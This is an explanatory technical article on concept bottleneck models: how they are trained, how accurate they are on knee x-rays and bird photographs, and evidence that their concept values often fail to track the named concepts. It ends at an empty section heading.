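# Concept bottleneck models: how they work, what they explain, and where a fixed list of concepts falls short

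## What a concept bottleneck is and why it was proposed

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that makes its prediction in two steps. It first estimates a list of properties that people have names for, then computes its answer from that list alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the name, uses the example of a model that grades the severity of knee osteoarthritis, a disease in which the joint wears down. The model estimates findings such as bone spurs from an x-ray, then computes the grade from those findings. In the paper's example, a radiologist working with the model might ask whether it detected a bone spur, and whether its grade would change if there were none. Because the model has a separate number for "bone spur", she can read that number, change it and see the resulting grade.

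She could do neither with most image classifiers. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Pixel values go in, each layer combines the numbers from the layer before, and the last layer gives the prediction. Developers supply examples with known answers, called training data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights in this arithmetic until the outputs come close to those answers. The developers then measure accuracy on test data kept out of training, since a network can do well on images it has already fitted and badly on new ones. When a network is trained straight from pixels to grade ("end to end"), none of the intermediate numbers has to represent a bone spur. Such a network is called a black box because, although anyone with access to it can print out these numbers, they have no meaning that a radiologist would recognise.

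*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways to make a model interpretable. Developers can limit themselves to models designed to be readable by people, or they can analyse a finished model afterwards. The second approach, called post-hoc explanation, suits a team that already has an accurate network and does not want to rebuild it. However, the explanation is separate from the model and may not match what the model does. One popular kind, the saliency map, marks the pixels that most affect the output. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which saliency maps from networks with random weights looked much like those from trained networks.

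Kim and colleagues' own method is also post-hoc, but it works with concepts instead of pixels. To find out whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras, an analyst collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, runs both through the network and records the numbers at one layer. A linear classifier separates the two groups, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary is the "concept activation vector" for stripes. For each zebra photograph, the analyst calculates whether a small step in that direction would raise the "zebra" score, then reports the fraction for which it would. Even a meaningless collection of images yields some vector, so Kim and colleagues typically repeat the procedure 500 times with fresh random photographs and keep only concepts with consistent results.

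Koh and colleagues objected to relying on such methods for two reasons. The network may never have learned the concept, and even when a direction predicts "narrow joint space" well, it is unclear how to alter the network's internal numbers to change only that concept. A concept activation vector is a probe that an analyst applies to a trained network, whereas a concept bottleneck is part of the network itself, and its developers choose the concepts before training.

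### The parts of the model

A concept is a property of the input that people can name and judge. The concept set, or vocabulary, is the list of k concepts that the model may use. The input is x, the values of the k concepts are c, and the label to predict is y. The concept predictor g maps x to k concept values, and the label predictor f maps those values to a label, so the whole model is y = f(g(x)).

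The image can affect the label only through the k concept values, which is why the model is called a bottleneck. A network with separate outputs for the concepts and the label also learns the concepts, but it is not a concept bottleneck model. Its label does not depend on its concept output, so the radiologist cannot change the label by editing the concepts.

Task accuracy measures how well f(g(x)) predicts the label, and concept accuracy measures how well g(x) predicts the concepts, averaged over all of them. Both matter to the radiologist. If the number called "bone spur" does not track bone spurs, replacing it with the true value may not lead to a sensible grade. Even high concept accuracy can mislead. Koh and colleagues note in passing that if the test images share an accidental pattern with the training images, a model can score well by picking up the pattern instead of the concept.

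Her second question, whether the grade would change without the spur, is about the model, not the patient's knee. Koh and colleagues illustrate the difference with swelling. Suppose swelling accompanies arthritis but does not cause it. Inducing swelling in a patient would then not affect whether the patient has arthritis. Correcting the model's value for swelling could still make its grade more accurate, because swelling is good evidence of the disease.

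### Knee x-rays and bird photographs

Koh and colleagues built their models on two datasets, and the details of both affect how much the results can show.

The knee x-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), a study of people who have knee osteoarthritis or are at high risk of it. The dataset has 36,369 data points from 4,172 patients, each covering one knee at one visit, with visits spanning four years. Koh and colleagues split the data by patient, so nobody's knees appear in both training and test sets: 2,456 people for training, 1,295 for testing, and 421 for validation, which is used to choose between versions of a model. The label is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a standard measure of severity that radiologists assign on a scale from 0 to 4. The concepts are ten graded findings. Eight are bone spurs and sclerosis (hardened bone), each graded separately at the inner and outer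 sides of the thighbone and shinbone. The other two are narrowing of the joint space on the inner and outer sides. The researchers started with 18 findings and dropped eight, including cysts and calcium deposits, because at least 95% of the training data showed no sign of them.

Radiologists use these same findings to decide the grade, so the concepts come close to defining the label, which makes the task a favourable one for a concept bottleneck. However, apart from joint space narrowing, the Initiative recorded the findings only for people who reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit. The researchers filled in zeros for everyone else, so a zero sometimes means that nobody looked for the finding. As a result, the concepts could not separate most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees, a small early case of a concept set that did not determine the label. Koh and colleagues dealt with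 this by merging the two grades, which left a four-level scale from 0 to 3.

The bird photographs come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), which has 11,788 images of 200 species, or about 59 per species. The task is to name the species, and the concepts are yes-or-no attributes such as a black wing or a particular beak shape. The original dataset has 312 of them for each image, and a single online worker with no expertise in birds supplied each answer. The answers are noisy. For the same species, one worker would mark the belly as red and another as rufous, a reddish brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crow photographs are marked "black wing", every crow photograph gets that label. They then kept only the 112 attributes that at least ten species share.

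After this clean-up, the attributes describe the species rather than the individual photograph. A young bird or a female with different plumage gets the attributes of the majority, and so does a bird whose belly is hidden. In principle, a network that recognised the species by any means could fill in all 112 attributes without locating any part of the bird, so high concept accuracy on CUB is weaker evidence than it looks. The knee data do not have this problem, because two knees with the same grade can have different findings.

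### From attributes to bottlenecks

The idea of a concept bottleneck predates the name. *CHOQOLATE* (2026), a paper on arranging concepts into hierarchies, traces it to attribute-based work published in 2009. In one of those papers, *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) built a system to decide whether two photographs show the same person. They trained 65 classifiers, each for a describable trait such as eyeglasses or wavy hair, and a final classifier that compared the two lists of trait scores. On a standard benchmark, this cut the error rate of the best earlier method by about 24%, although some traits were hard to detect (accuracy was 64% for wavy hair). Collecting the labels was the slow part, with online workers supplying more than 125,000 over a month for less than $5,000.

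Kumar and colleagues also suspected that many visual cues to identity can't be described concisely in words. So they built a second set of classifiers that measured how much a mouth, a nose or another part of a face resembled that of one of 60 reference people. These reduced errors by 26%, slightly more than the describable traits did. The two sets together reduced errors by 32%, so the vocabulary of describable traits already left out information useful for the task.

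The other paper, *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009), used attributes for a different purpose, to recognise animals for which it had no training images. It relied on an existing table of how strongly people associate 85 attributes with each of 50 kinds of animal. A system can learn to detect the attributes from photographs of some animals and then identify a new animal by its row in the table. The paper's image collection became a public benchmark of 30,475 pictures, according to *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification*, a page from ISTA, the Austrian research institute that hosts it.

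End-to-end networks soon overtook these systems in accuracy. According to Koh and colleagues, this led to a widespread belief that using readable concepts meant giving up accuracy, and bottleneck models survived mainly in settings with very few training examples per class. The need to annotate concepts for each training sample also held the approach back, a constraint that *CHOQOLATE* stresses.

A prominent counterexample came from eye medicine. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018), a collaboration between the AI company DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, describes a system that reads three-dimensional retinal scans with two networks. The first turns the scan into a map that assigns each point to one of 15 classes, covering anatomy, signs of disease and imaging artefacts. The second receives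 only the map and recommends one of four referral decisions, from "urgent" to "observation only". On 997 patients, the system made the wrong referral in 5.5% of cases, compared with 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best of eight human experts who saw the same scans. A network the team trained to go directly from scan to referral also had a 5.5% error rate, so in this case the readable middle step did not reduce accuracy.

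It also made the system easier to adapt to a new scanner. On scans from another manufacturer's machine, the error rate rose to 46.6%. De Fauw and colleagues retrained the first network with 152 additional scans from the new machine and left the second network unchanged, and the error rate fell to 3.4% on 116 test patients. They pointed out that a clinician can inspect the map in ambiguous cases. Such cases are common, since the eight experts agreed with one another on only 63.5% of cases. They also warned that the map might not contain all the information needed for other diagnoses. As in a concept bottleneck model, one part of the system describes the input and another makes the prediction from that description, but the map is a picture and not a list of concepts, so it has no single value for a doctor to correct.

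Koh and colleagues presented their work as a return to this classic idea. They added a general method for turning an ordinary network into a bottleneck model if the training data include concept labels. They reported accuracy close to that of end-to-end networks on both datasets. Their more novel contribution was to study what happens when a person corrects the model's concept predictions while it is in use, which earlier work had not explored.

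### Growth of the field and the advantages claimed

Researchers took up the idea slowly at first. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 papers on concept bottleneck models: two from 2020, two from 2021, six from 2022, 11 from 2023, 33 from 2024 and 50 from 2025. The number jumped partly because vision-language models, which are trained on images with captions, can score how well a phrase fits an image, so developers have much less to label by hand. Over 80% of the surveyed papers deal only with images.

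Knab and colleagues list three advantages over black-box models, which they illustrate with photographs of rooms. First, a user can see how the model reached its prediction, for example that high values for "indoor" and "brightness" led to "living room", as long as f is simple enough to read (it is often a single weighted sum). Second, a user can correct mistakes. If the model wrongly gives "bed" a value of 0.8, the user can set it to zero, and the prediction changes to "living room" without retraining. Third, a developer can debug a wrong prediction by checking whether the concept values were wrong, in which case the fault lies with g, or whether f produced the wrong label from correct values. All three advantages assume that each value measures the concept it is named after, and later experiments give reasons to doubt that it always does.

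The survey also distinguishes concept bottleneck models from two approaches that people easily confuse with them. A prototype network classifies an image by its resemblance to typical examples learned in training, and it does not predict named concepts. A sparse autoencoder breaks down the activity of an already trained network into many features, only a few of which are active at a time, and people have to work out afterwards what each feature stands for. In a standard concept bottleneck, the concepts are named before training. However, some researchers now build bottlenecks from sparse-autoencoder features, so the distinction between the two is less clear than it was in 2020.

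## The two-stage architecture and how it is trained

In the formula y = f(g(x)), the input x is a list of d numbers, such as the pixel values of an x-ray. The function g maps x to k numbers, one for each concept, and f maps those k numbers to a label y. To fit g and f, developers need training examples of the form (x, c, y), where c holds the true value of every concept. They need these values only during training, because the trained model estimates the concepts from x alone.

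A made-up model with two concepts shows the arithmetic. Let "spur" and "narrowing" each run from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), and let f be a weighted sum:

grade = 0.2 + 1.0 × spur + 1.6 × narrowing

For one x-ray, g returns 0.2 for the spur and 0.9 for narrowing. The grade is then 1.84, which is the sum of 0.2 from the spur, 1.44 from narrowing, and a constant 0.2 that is added for every knee. Nothing else in the x-ray affects the grade, so any two x-rays with these concept values get the same grade, however different they look.

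### Turning an ordinary network into a bottleneck

Koh and colleagues convert an existing network by resizing one layer to k units, one for each concept, and adding a loss for each unit. A loss measures how far a prediction is from the truth, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce it. If developers only resized the layer, its units could stand for anything. The added losses train each unit to match its own concept.

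For the knee x-rays, the researchers started from ResNet-18, an image network that had learned general visual features from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They retrained its last 12 convolutional layers on x-rays and added a layer that turns the features into ten concept values. Their f was a small three-layer network. Both parts used squared error as the loss because findings and grades are ordered numbers.

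For the birds, g was a larger pretrained network, Inception-v3, with 112 outputs, and f was a single linear layer computing a weighted sum of the attributes for each species. A person can read this f as a table of weights, while the knee model's f is harder to read, even though its ten inputs have names. In the bird data, "no" labels outnumber "yes" labels by about nine to one on average, so the researchers gave "yes" labels more weight in the loss. Otherwise the network could have kept its loss low by predicting "no" for nearly everything.

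### Three ways to train the two parts

Let L(a, b) be the loss when the model predicts a and the truth is b. The index i runs over training examples and j over concepts. (L can be a different function for concepts and for labels.)

Independent training fits each part to true values, without reference to the other part:

g minimises Σᵢ Σⱼ L(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)

f minimises Σᵢ L(f(cᵢ), yᵢ)

Suppose a radiologist recorded no spur, clear narrowing and a grade of 2 for the x-ray above. Then f learns to map (0, 1) to 2, but in use it receives g's estimates, (0.2, 0.9). According to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), this scheme keeps the concepts closest to their human meaning because f learns from true concepts, but the mismatch between training and use tends to lower accuracy.

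Sequential training fits g in the same way, freezes it, and then fits f to g's outputs:

f minimises Σᵢ L(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

Now f learns from (0.2, 0.9) → 2. If g usually underestimates narrowing, f can compensate with a larger weight. This removes the mismatch, and the label still doesn't influence g. But, as Knab and colleagues point out, a person who wants to edit a concept may not know what values g typically produces for it.

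Joint training fits both parts at once:

f and g minimise Σᵢ [ L(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ]

The weight λ, a positive number, sets how much a concept error counts relative to a label error. In the example, the squared label error is (1.84 − 2)² = 0.0256, and the squared concept errors add up to 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05. Raising either concept value would bring the grade closer to 2, but it would make the narrowing value more accurate and the spur value less accurate. Suppose g raised the spur value from 0.2 to 0.36. The grade would be exactly 2, while the squared concept errors would add up to 0.1396. With λ = 1, the total loss would rise from 0.0756 to 0.1396, so training would work against the change. With λ = 0.01, the total loss would fall from 0.0261 to 0.0014, so training would favour the change, and the number called "spur" would partly serve to get the grade right.

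Joint training produces a standard black-box model as λ approaches 0, because the concept term vanishes. As λ grows without bound, joint training becomes sequential training, because even a small concept error outweighs any label error. The concept labels alone then determine g, and f adapts to g's outputs.

Koh and colleagues tried several values of λ and kept the one with the highest task accuracy among those that preserved high concept accuracy on the validation data. This gave λ = 1 for the knees and λ = 0.01 for the birds. The two values aren't comparable, because the tasks use different losses and the concept term sums over ten findings for the knees and 112 attributes for the birds. On the knees, λ = 0.01 was too low: the predicted concept values differed from the true ones, and replacing them with the true values slightly increased the error.

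Later experiments on the bird photographs show that joint training can make concept predictions much less accurate. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, built a model in which each concept value depends on only a small patch of the photograph. They trained it once on concepts alone and once jointly, then measured how well a linear classifier could identify the species from the concept values. Joint training raised the classifier's accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%.

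*Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a smaller effect. It proposes a model that ranks its concepts and can predict from the first few alone. With 16 concepts, an ordinary joint model identified 65.84% of birds and the ranked model identified 63.24%. The paper attributes the difference to the ordinary model being freer to distort its concepts for the task.

The choice of scheme does not always matter this much. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares all three training schemes on MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of manufactured objects, some with defects. Joint and independent training performed similarly. Knab and colleagues find that joint and sequential training are both widely used in the literature and that no scheme is dominant.

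### What the label predictor receives

A knee finding is already a graded quantity, so its estimate can go straight into f. For a yes-or-no concept, developers can give f a score, a probability, or a 0 or 1. The concept predictor first computes the score s, which can be any number and is higher when the concept seems more likely. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), converts s into a probability, so a score of −1.39 becomes 0.2 and a score of 2.20 becomes 0.9. A cut-off at 0.5 then turns these probabilities into 0 ("no") and 1 ("yes").

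A model that passes scores or probabilities to f has a soft bottleneck, and one that passes only 0s and 1s has a hard bottleneck. In the example, a hard bottleneck would send (0, 1) to f and give a grade of 1.8 instead of 1.84. It would also treat a narrowing probability of 0.51 the same as one of 0.99. Soft values preserve the difference between a doubtful case and a clear one, but they can carry information unrelated to the concept. Most of the models that Knab and colleagues surveyed use continuous values.

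The choice between scores and probabilities also affects accuracy. In the bird models of Koh and colleagues, f received scores under sequential and joint training. When they gave the joint model's f probabilities instead, the model's error rose from 0.199 to 0.224. They suspected the sigmoid made the network harder to train because it squeezes all large scores into a narrow range near 1. However, probabilities are easier for a person to enter by hand. Someone who sees a black wing can enter a probability of 1, but wouldn't know which score to use.

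Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, compared soft and hard bottlenecks. With joint training on the birds, the soft version was 70.8% accurate at identifying species and the hard version 65.0%. On AwA2, a collection of animal photographs with 85 attributes, the figures were 87.6% and 85.3%. With independent training, the soft version was 1.6 points ahead on the animals but half a point behind on the birds.

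### Accuracy on knees and birds

Koh and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of the three schemes with a black box. Their black box, the standard model, had the same architecture as the bottleneck models, including the layer of k units, but was trained only on labels. For the knees, the error is the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and true grade on the scale from 0 to 3. For the birds, it is the fraction of photographs assigned the wrong species.

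| Model | Knee grade (RMSE) | Bird species (error rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 0.240 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.243 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.199 |
| Standard model | 0.441 | 0.175 |
| Standard model without the k-unit layer | 0.443 | 0.173 |
| Multitask model | 0.425 | 0.162 |

On the knee data, all three bottleneck models were slightly more accurate than the standard model, but only the sequential and joint models' leads were larger than the variation between training runs. On the bird data, all three were less accurate than the standard model. Joint training closed most of that gap, leaving 2.4 percentage points, and the joint model got 3.1% of attributes wrong, compared with 3.4% for the other two. On the knee data, its concept error was slightly higher than theirs (0.543, against 0.529 for independent and 0.527 for sequential training).

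The standard model's results are almost the same with or without the k-unit layer, so representing each bird image with only 112 numbers barely reduced accuracy. The loss of accuracy came from requiring those numbers to match the 112 attributes.

The multitask model is not a concept bottleneck model because it predicts the concepts and the label through separate outputs from its last hidden layer, with an additional loss for the concepts. It can therefore predict different species for two photographs with identical concept predictions. Another common design feeds both the image and the predicted concepts into f. Editing a concept can then change the label, but a user who changes "bone spur" cannot tell what information about the spur f still gets directly from the image.

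The multitask model is a fairer comparison than the standard model because it was trained with the same concept labels as the bottleneck models. It was the most accurate model on the bird task, 3.7 points ahead of the joint bottleneck. On the knee task, it achieved about two-thirds of the improvement that the sequential and joint models made over the standard model. Much of their advantage on the knee task may therefore come from the extra labels, which any network can use, rather than from the bottleneck.

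### Smaller datasets and changed backgrounds

Concept labels can also reduce the number of images needed to train a model. When Koh and colleagues retrained their models on random subsets of the knee data, the sequential bottleneck with about 25% of the full dataset performed about as well as the standard model with all of it. Each of those x-rays came with ten findings in addition to the grade, so training required fewer images but more labels for each one. That can be worthwhile in medicine, where a new x-ray may be expensive and a doctor who is already looking at one can record a few more findings with little extra work. There was no comparable saving on the bird data. The joint and standard models were more accurate than the other two at every dataset size, with the joint model slightly ahead of the standard one when data were scarce.

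*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case, using artificial tasks built so that the exact rule from concepts to label was known. In one task, a model sees a picture of a completed Sudoku board with handwritten digits and decides whether it is valid. There are 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and a board is valid only if all 27 are correct. The researchers generated 1,000 boards and let each model abstain when unsure, but required 99% accuracy on the boards it labeled. A standard concept bottleneck model could label 79.8% of the boards, and a network trained end to end could label 2.6%. Skirzyński and colleagues think this is probably because the bottleneck model learns to check a row separately from learning to combine the checks, while the other network has to learn the whole rule at once.

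A bottleneck may also help when a misleading pattern in the training images disappears later. To test this, Koh and colleagues made a dataset called TravelingBirds. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new scene, using one randomly chosen type of scene for each species. For the test images they shuffled the pairing, so a species that always appeared against the sky in training might appear on grass. The standard model's error was 0.627, compared with 0.482 for the independent and joint bottleneck models and 0.496 for the sequential one.

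Their explanation is that many species share an attribute such as a black wing, so the network is trained on black wings against many backgrounds and is less likely to associate them with any one scene, whereas each species always appeared in the same type of scene. But the bottleneck models still misidentified almost half the birds, and their concept errors were about twice as high as on the original photographs. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust. If all birds with black wings had appeared in forests, black wings would have been correlated with that background too.

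### When a bottleneck should help: the linear case

Koh and colleagues also analysed a case simple enough to solve on paper. The input x consists of d independent, normally distributed numbers. Each of the k concepts in c is a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise with variance σc², and the label y is a weighted sum of the concepts plus noise with variance σy². They compared an independent bottleneck, which consists of two linear regressions (x to c, then c to y), with a single regression from x to y. For each, they calculated the excess error, which is the mean squared error minus that of the best possible predictor.

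With a large number n of training examples, the excess error of the single regression is about d(σc² + σy²)/n. It has d weights to estimate, and both kinds of noise blur every one of them. The excess error of the bottleneck is at most about (dσc² + kσy²)/n. Its first stage still depends on all d inputs, but only the concept noise affects it, and the label noise affects only the k weights of f. Dividing the second expression by the first gives their bound:

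excess error of bottleneck ÷ excess error of standard model ≤ ((k/d)σy² + σc²) / (σy² + σc²)

A bottleneck therefore helps most when there are far fewer concepts than inputs and the concepts are much less noisy than the label. With 1,000 inputs, ten concepts, label noise σy² = 1 and concept noise σc² = 0.1, the bottleneck has at most 10% of the standard model's excess error. Swapping the two noise levels raises this bound to 91%.

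The calculation assumes that the inputs affect the label only through the concepts. Under that assumption the ratio can never exceed 1, so the bound cannot show whether the vocabulary leaves out something important. The advantage is also limited to learning speed, since both excess errors shrink towards zero as n grows. The knee data, with ten findings and images of 512 by 512 pixels, clearly meet the first condition, but it is less certain that they meet the second. Two radiologists read each grade, and a third settled some of their disagreements, but only one radiologist read each finding other than joint space narrowing.

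### Current designs and the gap to black-box models

Both parts of the model have changed since 2020, g more than f. According to Knab and colleagues, many recent systems build g on a large pretrained encoder, often CLIP, a vision-language model that turns images and phrases into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that can be compared. Conventional image networks such as ResNet remain common, and systems for medical images or video often use encoders made for those inputs. A single linear layer is by far the most common choice for f, but some systems use small neural networks, logical rules, networks that operate on graphs of related concepts, or a language model that reasons over the concepts.

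Combining a frozen encoder with linear layers can defeat the purpose of the bottleneck. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*. Let z be the embedding of an image. If the concept values are Az for some matrix A, and f multiplies them by another matrix B, the label scores are B(Az) = (BA)z, which is a single linear map from embedding to label. With enough concepts, it can be any linear map, whatever the concepts are called. Tapli and colleagues confirmed this on ImageNet100, a set of 100 image classes, where linear models were more than 85% accurate with random strings of letters as "concepts". They then gave g a second layer, with a step between the layers that sets negative values to zero. The two stages no longer reduced to a single linear map, and irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy by roughly 25 points.

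How much accuracy a bottleneck model loses in 2026 depends heavily on the encoder, the source of the concepts and the black box used for comparison. Tapli and colleagues used a linear classifier on the same embeddings as their black box. With a ResNet-50 encoder, their bottleneck model was 85.47% accurate on ImageNet100, compared with 91.30% for the black box. On Places365, a harder task of recognising types of scene, the bottleneck model was 35.44% accurate and the black box 47.33%. The bottleneck model was trained with distillation, which means training f to match the black box's outputs as well as the true labels. Without distillation, its accuracy was 82.27% on ImageNet100 and 33.64% on Places365.

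On ImageNet100, better components brought the bottleneck's accuracy close to the black box's. Using a different vision-language model to supply the concept values raised accuracy to 90.12% with the same ResNet encoder. With the strongest encoder Tapli and colleagues tried, the bottleneck was 96.14% accurate and the black box 96.56%. They caution that they have not yet established how far their distilled models rely on information outside the named concepts.

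The accuracy gap can also be small when an algorithm discovers the concepts. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a large pool of features from a sparse autoencoder and repeatedly adds the one that best explains where the bottleneck still disagrees with a black box. The features are named only after they are selected. Over six image datasets, the models used 145 concepts on average and were 0.4 percentage points less accurate than a black box on the same frozen encoder. When the models sorted news articles by topic, the gap was 0.18 points. However, because the method selects features for agreement with the black box, the bottleneck will reproduce any misleading shortcut the black box relies on. The results are also weak evidence about concept lists that people write in advance.

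A second artificial task from Skirzyński and colleagues makes it easier to isolate the effect of the vocabulary. Models sort pictures of cartoon robots into two types, and the researchers know which body parts decide the type. A black box was 88% accurate. A concept bottleneck model with exactly the right concepts was 84.5% accurate before any human corrections, because it predicted some of them incorrectly. With concepts that annotators might list after seeing only some of the robots, accuracy fell to 77.6%. When language or vision-language models chose or labelled the concepts, accuracy was between 72% and 74%.

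On the bird photographs, the reported accuracy gap between black boxes and bottleneck models has grown since 2020, mainly because the black boxes have improved. Galliamov and colleagues report 91.9% accuracy for their black box, compared with 82.5% for the standard model of 2020. Their four basic bottleneck models, soft and hard, scored between 63.9% and 70.8%, and the best of their newer variants reached 77.8%. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* reports similar figures for basic models, 69.87% with sequential training and 70.38% with independent training. The gap is much smaller on the animal photographs, where a black box scored 89.3% and basic bottleneck models scored between 83.6% and 87.6%.

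The field relies heavily on the bird dataset. Of 123 papers that Skirzyński and colleagues examined, 72 used it and six used the knee x-rays. Yet Saralajew and colleagues found that accuracy on this dataset is a poor measure of how well a model uses its concepts. They gave classifiers the attributes that annotators had recorded for each photograph, without the image, and the best one identified the species correctly in only 37.5% of cases. The annotations are noisy, so this is not a strict upper limit on accuracy. But joint concept bottleneck models were far more accurate than the recorded attributes alone could explain, reaching 58.2% when trained on the same per-photograph labels and 72.6% when trained on majority-vote labels.

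## What the concept layer explains

Suppose a concept bottleneck model grades a knee as 2, with a value of 0.9 for "narrowing" and 0.2 for "bone spur". These values explain the grade only if three premises hold:

1. The image affects the grade only through the concept values.
2. Each value means what its name says, so 0.9 for "narrowing" reflects a narrow joint space.
3. A person can follow how f turns the values into a grade.

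The architecture ensures that f receives only the concept values, but a value can carry information beyond its concept, a problem known as leakage (discussed later). The other two premises depend on what g has learned and how complicated f is.

### Reading a concept from a black box

A developer can also get concept values without a bottleneck, by training a black box on labels alone and then fitting a probe, a small model that predicts a concept from the network's internal numbers. Koh and colleagues found that probes predicted concepts less accurately than bottleneck models did. On the knee x-rays, the best linear probe had an average concept error (RMSE) of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck models. On the birds, the probe got 9% of attributes wrong and the bottleneck models got 3% wrong. The F1 score, which gives no credit for correct "no" answers, was 0.77 for the probe and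 0.92 for the bottleneck models.

This is expected, because the bottleneck's g was trained to predict the concepts, while the probe could only recombine what the black box had learned for its own task. Still, a team that knows which findings radiologists use can predict those findings more accurately with a bottleneck than with a probe.

Even a perfectly accurate probe would show only that the information is present in the network, not that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, points out that a layer can hold information that is left over from earlier processing and that no later step uses.

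Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, demonstrated this with language models that predict whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some models only on sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered the tense of other sentences with 78% to 83% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The probes did about as well on models trained on mixed tenses. Much of the tense information came from the models' word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text.

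Vision models show the same mismatch. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a network that counts shapes in an image. In its final layers, a probe could read the total count from a single patch containing a shape, with over 90% accuracy. But replacing that patch's internal numbers with those from an image with a different count didn't change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the same replacement changed the answer, even though probes recovered the count poorly there.

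*Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposes a stronger test, which is to remove a property from the network's internal numbers and measure the effect on its task. A concept bottleneck makes a similar test easy, because anyone can change the value for "bone spur" and recompute the grade. If f is linear, the concept's weight already gives the change in the grade per unit change in the value.

### Errors in seeing and errors in reasoning

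The two stages also help a reader find the source of a mistake. Suppose the made-up model from earlier, grade = 0.2 + 1.0 × spur + 1.6 × narrowing, is given a knee that a radiologist grades as 2. She sees clear narrowing and no spur, but g returns 0.2 for the spur and 0.3 for narrowing, which gives a grade of 0.88. When she corrects these values to 0 and 1, the grade rises to 1.8, so most of the error came from g missing the narrowing.

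For another knee, g correctly returns 0 for both findings, but the model's grade is 0.2 and the radiologist's is 2. She has no concept value to correct, so either f has the wrong weights or the list lacks a finding that she used.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, report figures that allow the same diagnosis for a whole dataset. They trained f on the true knee findings. Its error in predicting the grade was 0.44 when it was given g's estimates of the findings and 0.16 when it was given the true ones. Since f was the same both times, most of the model's error on these x-rays came from errors in g's estimates.

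This kind of diagnosis depends on each value measuring the concept it is named after. Suppose the value for "curved beak" tracks the bird's species instead. Saralajew and colleagues point out that f then learns to treat it as evidence of the species. If a person inspects the beak and corrects the value, f still treats the new value as evidence of the species, so the change in the prediction doesn't reflect what the person saw.

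### Whether the values match their names

High concept accuracy is not enough to establish what the concept layer explains, especially on the bird photographs, where the standard labels describe the species rather than the individual bird. Saralajew and colleagues compared these labels with the original annotations of individual photographs and found agreement in only about 82% of cases, or about 84% when they counted only cases where the annotator was certain.

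A network that reported only what each photograph showed would therefore match the standard labels about 82% of the time, while the bottleneck models of Koh and colleagues matched them about 97% of the time. Some of the disagreement comes from annotators' mistakes, so a careful observer might do better than 82%. But no observer can see a leg outside the frame, so a model that still matches the standard label for leg colour must be inferring it from something else.

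Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps to see which parts of an image influenced individual concept values. For "wing pattern", the marked pixels covered the whole bird, and for "leg color", none of the saliency methods they tried marked the leg. This happened with both independent and joint training, so pressure from the species label during training can't be the whole explanation. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023), which used a different saliency method, found that the bird's eye influenced many concept values. It also found that a model could predict an attribute such as bill length when that part of the bird wasn't visible.

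However, saliency maps are weak evidence because networks with random weights can produce similar ones. Margeloiu and colleagues themselves suspected that existing methods might not suit concept bottlenecks.

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, ran a more direct test by changing the image. If a concept's value depends on the part of the bird it is named after, hiding that part should change the value, and hiding another part should not. They blacked out one part at a time. On a scale from 0 to 1, hiding the concept's own part changed its value by an average of 0.113, and hiding an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. In one example, the prediction for tail colour stayed the same with the tail blacked out. Raman and colleagues think the model was inferring the colour from the body or head.

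Both averages are probably small partly because most birds lack most of the attributes, and hiding a wing that isn't red need not change the prediction that the bird lacks red wings. This doesn't explain why hiding the wrong part changed the values almost as much as hiding the right one. The gap was wider on photographs of everyday scenes, where the concepts were objects such as bowls and spoons. Hiding the object itself changed the values by 0.144, while hiding an unrelated object changed them by 0.095.

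A harsher test used simple drawings with a triangle or a square at each of several positions. The shapes were independent of one another, and the networks identified all of them correctly. Raman and colleagues then searched for the changes elsewhere in the drawing that would most alter the predicted value for one position. On average they could change it by at least 0.4, and in seven-layer networks by more than 0.9. The predictions therefore depended on parts of the drawing outside the relevant region, even though the shapes were uncorrelated. But this is a worst case, since the altered drawings may look nothing like the images a model is given in use.

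### Why the values drift from their names

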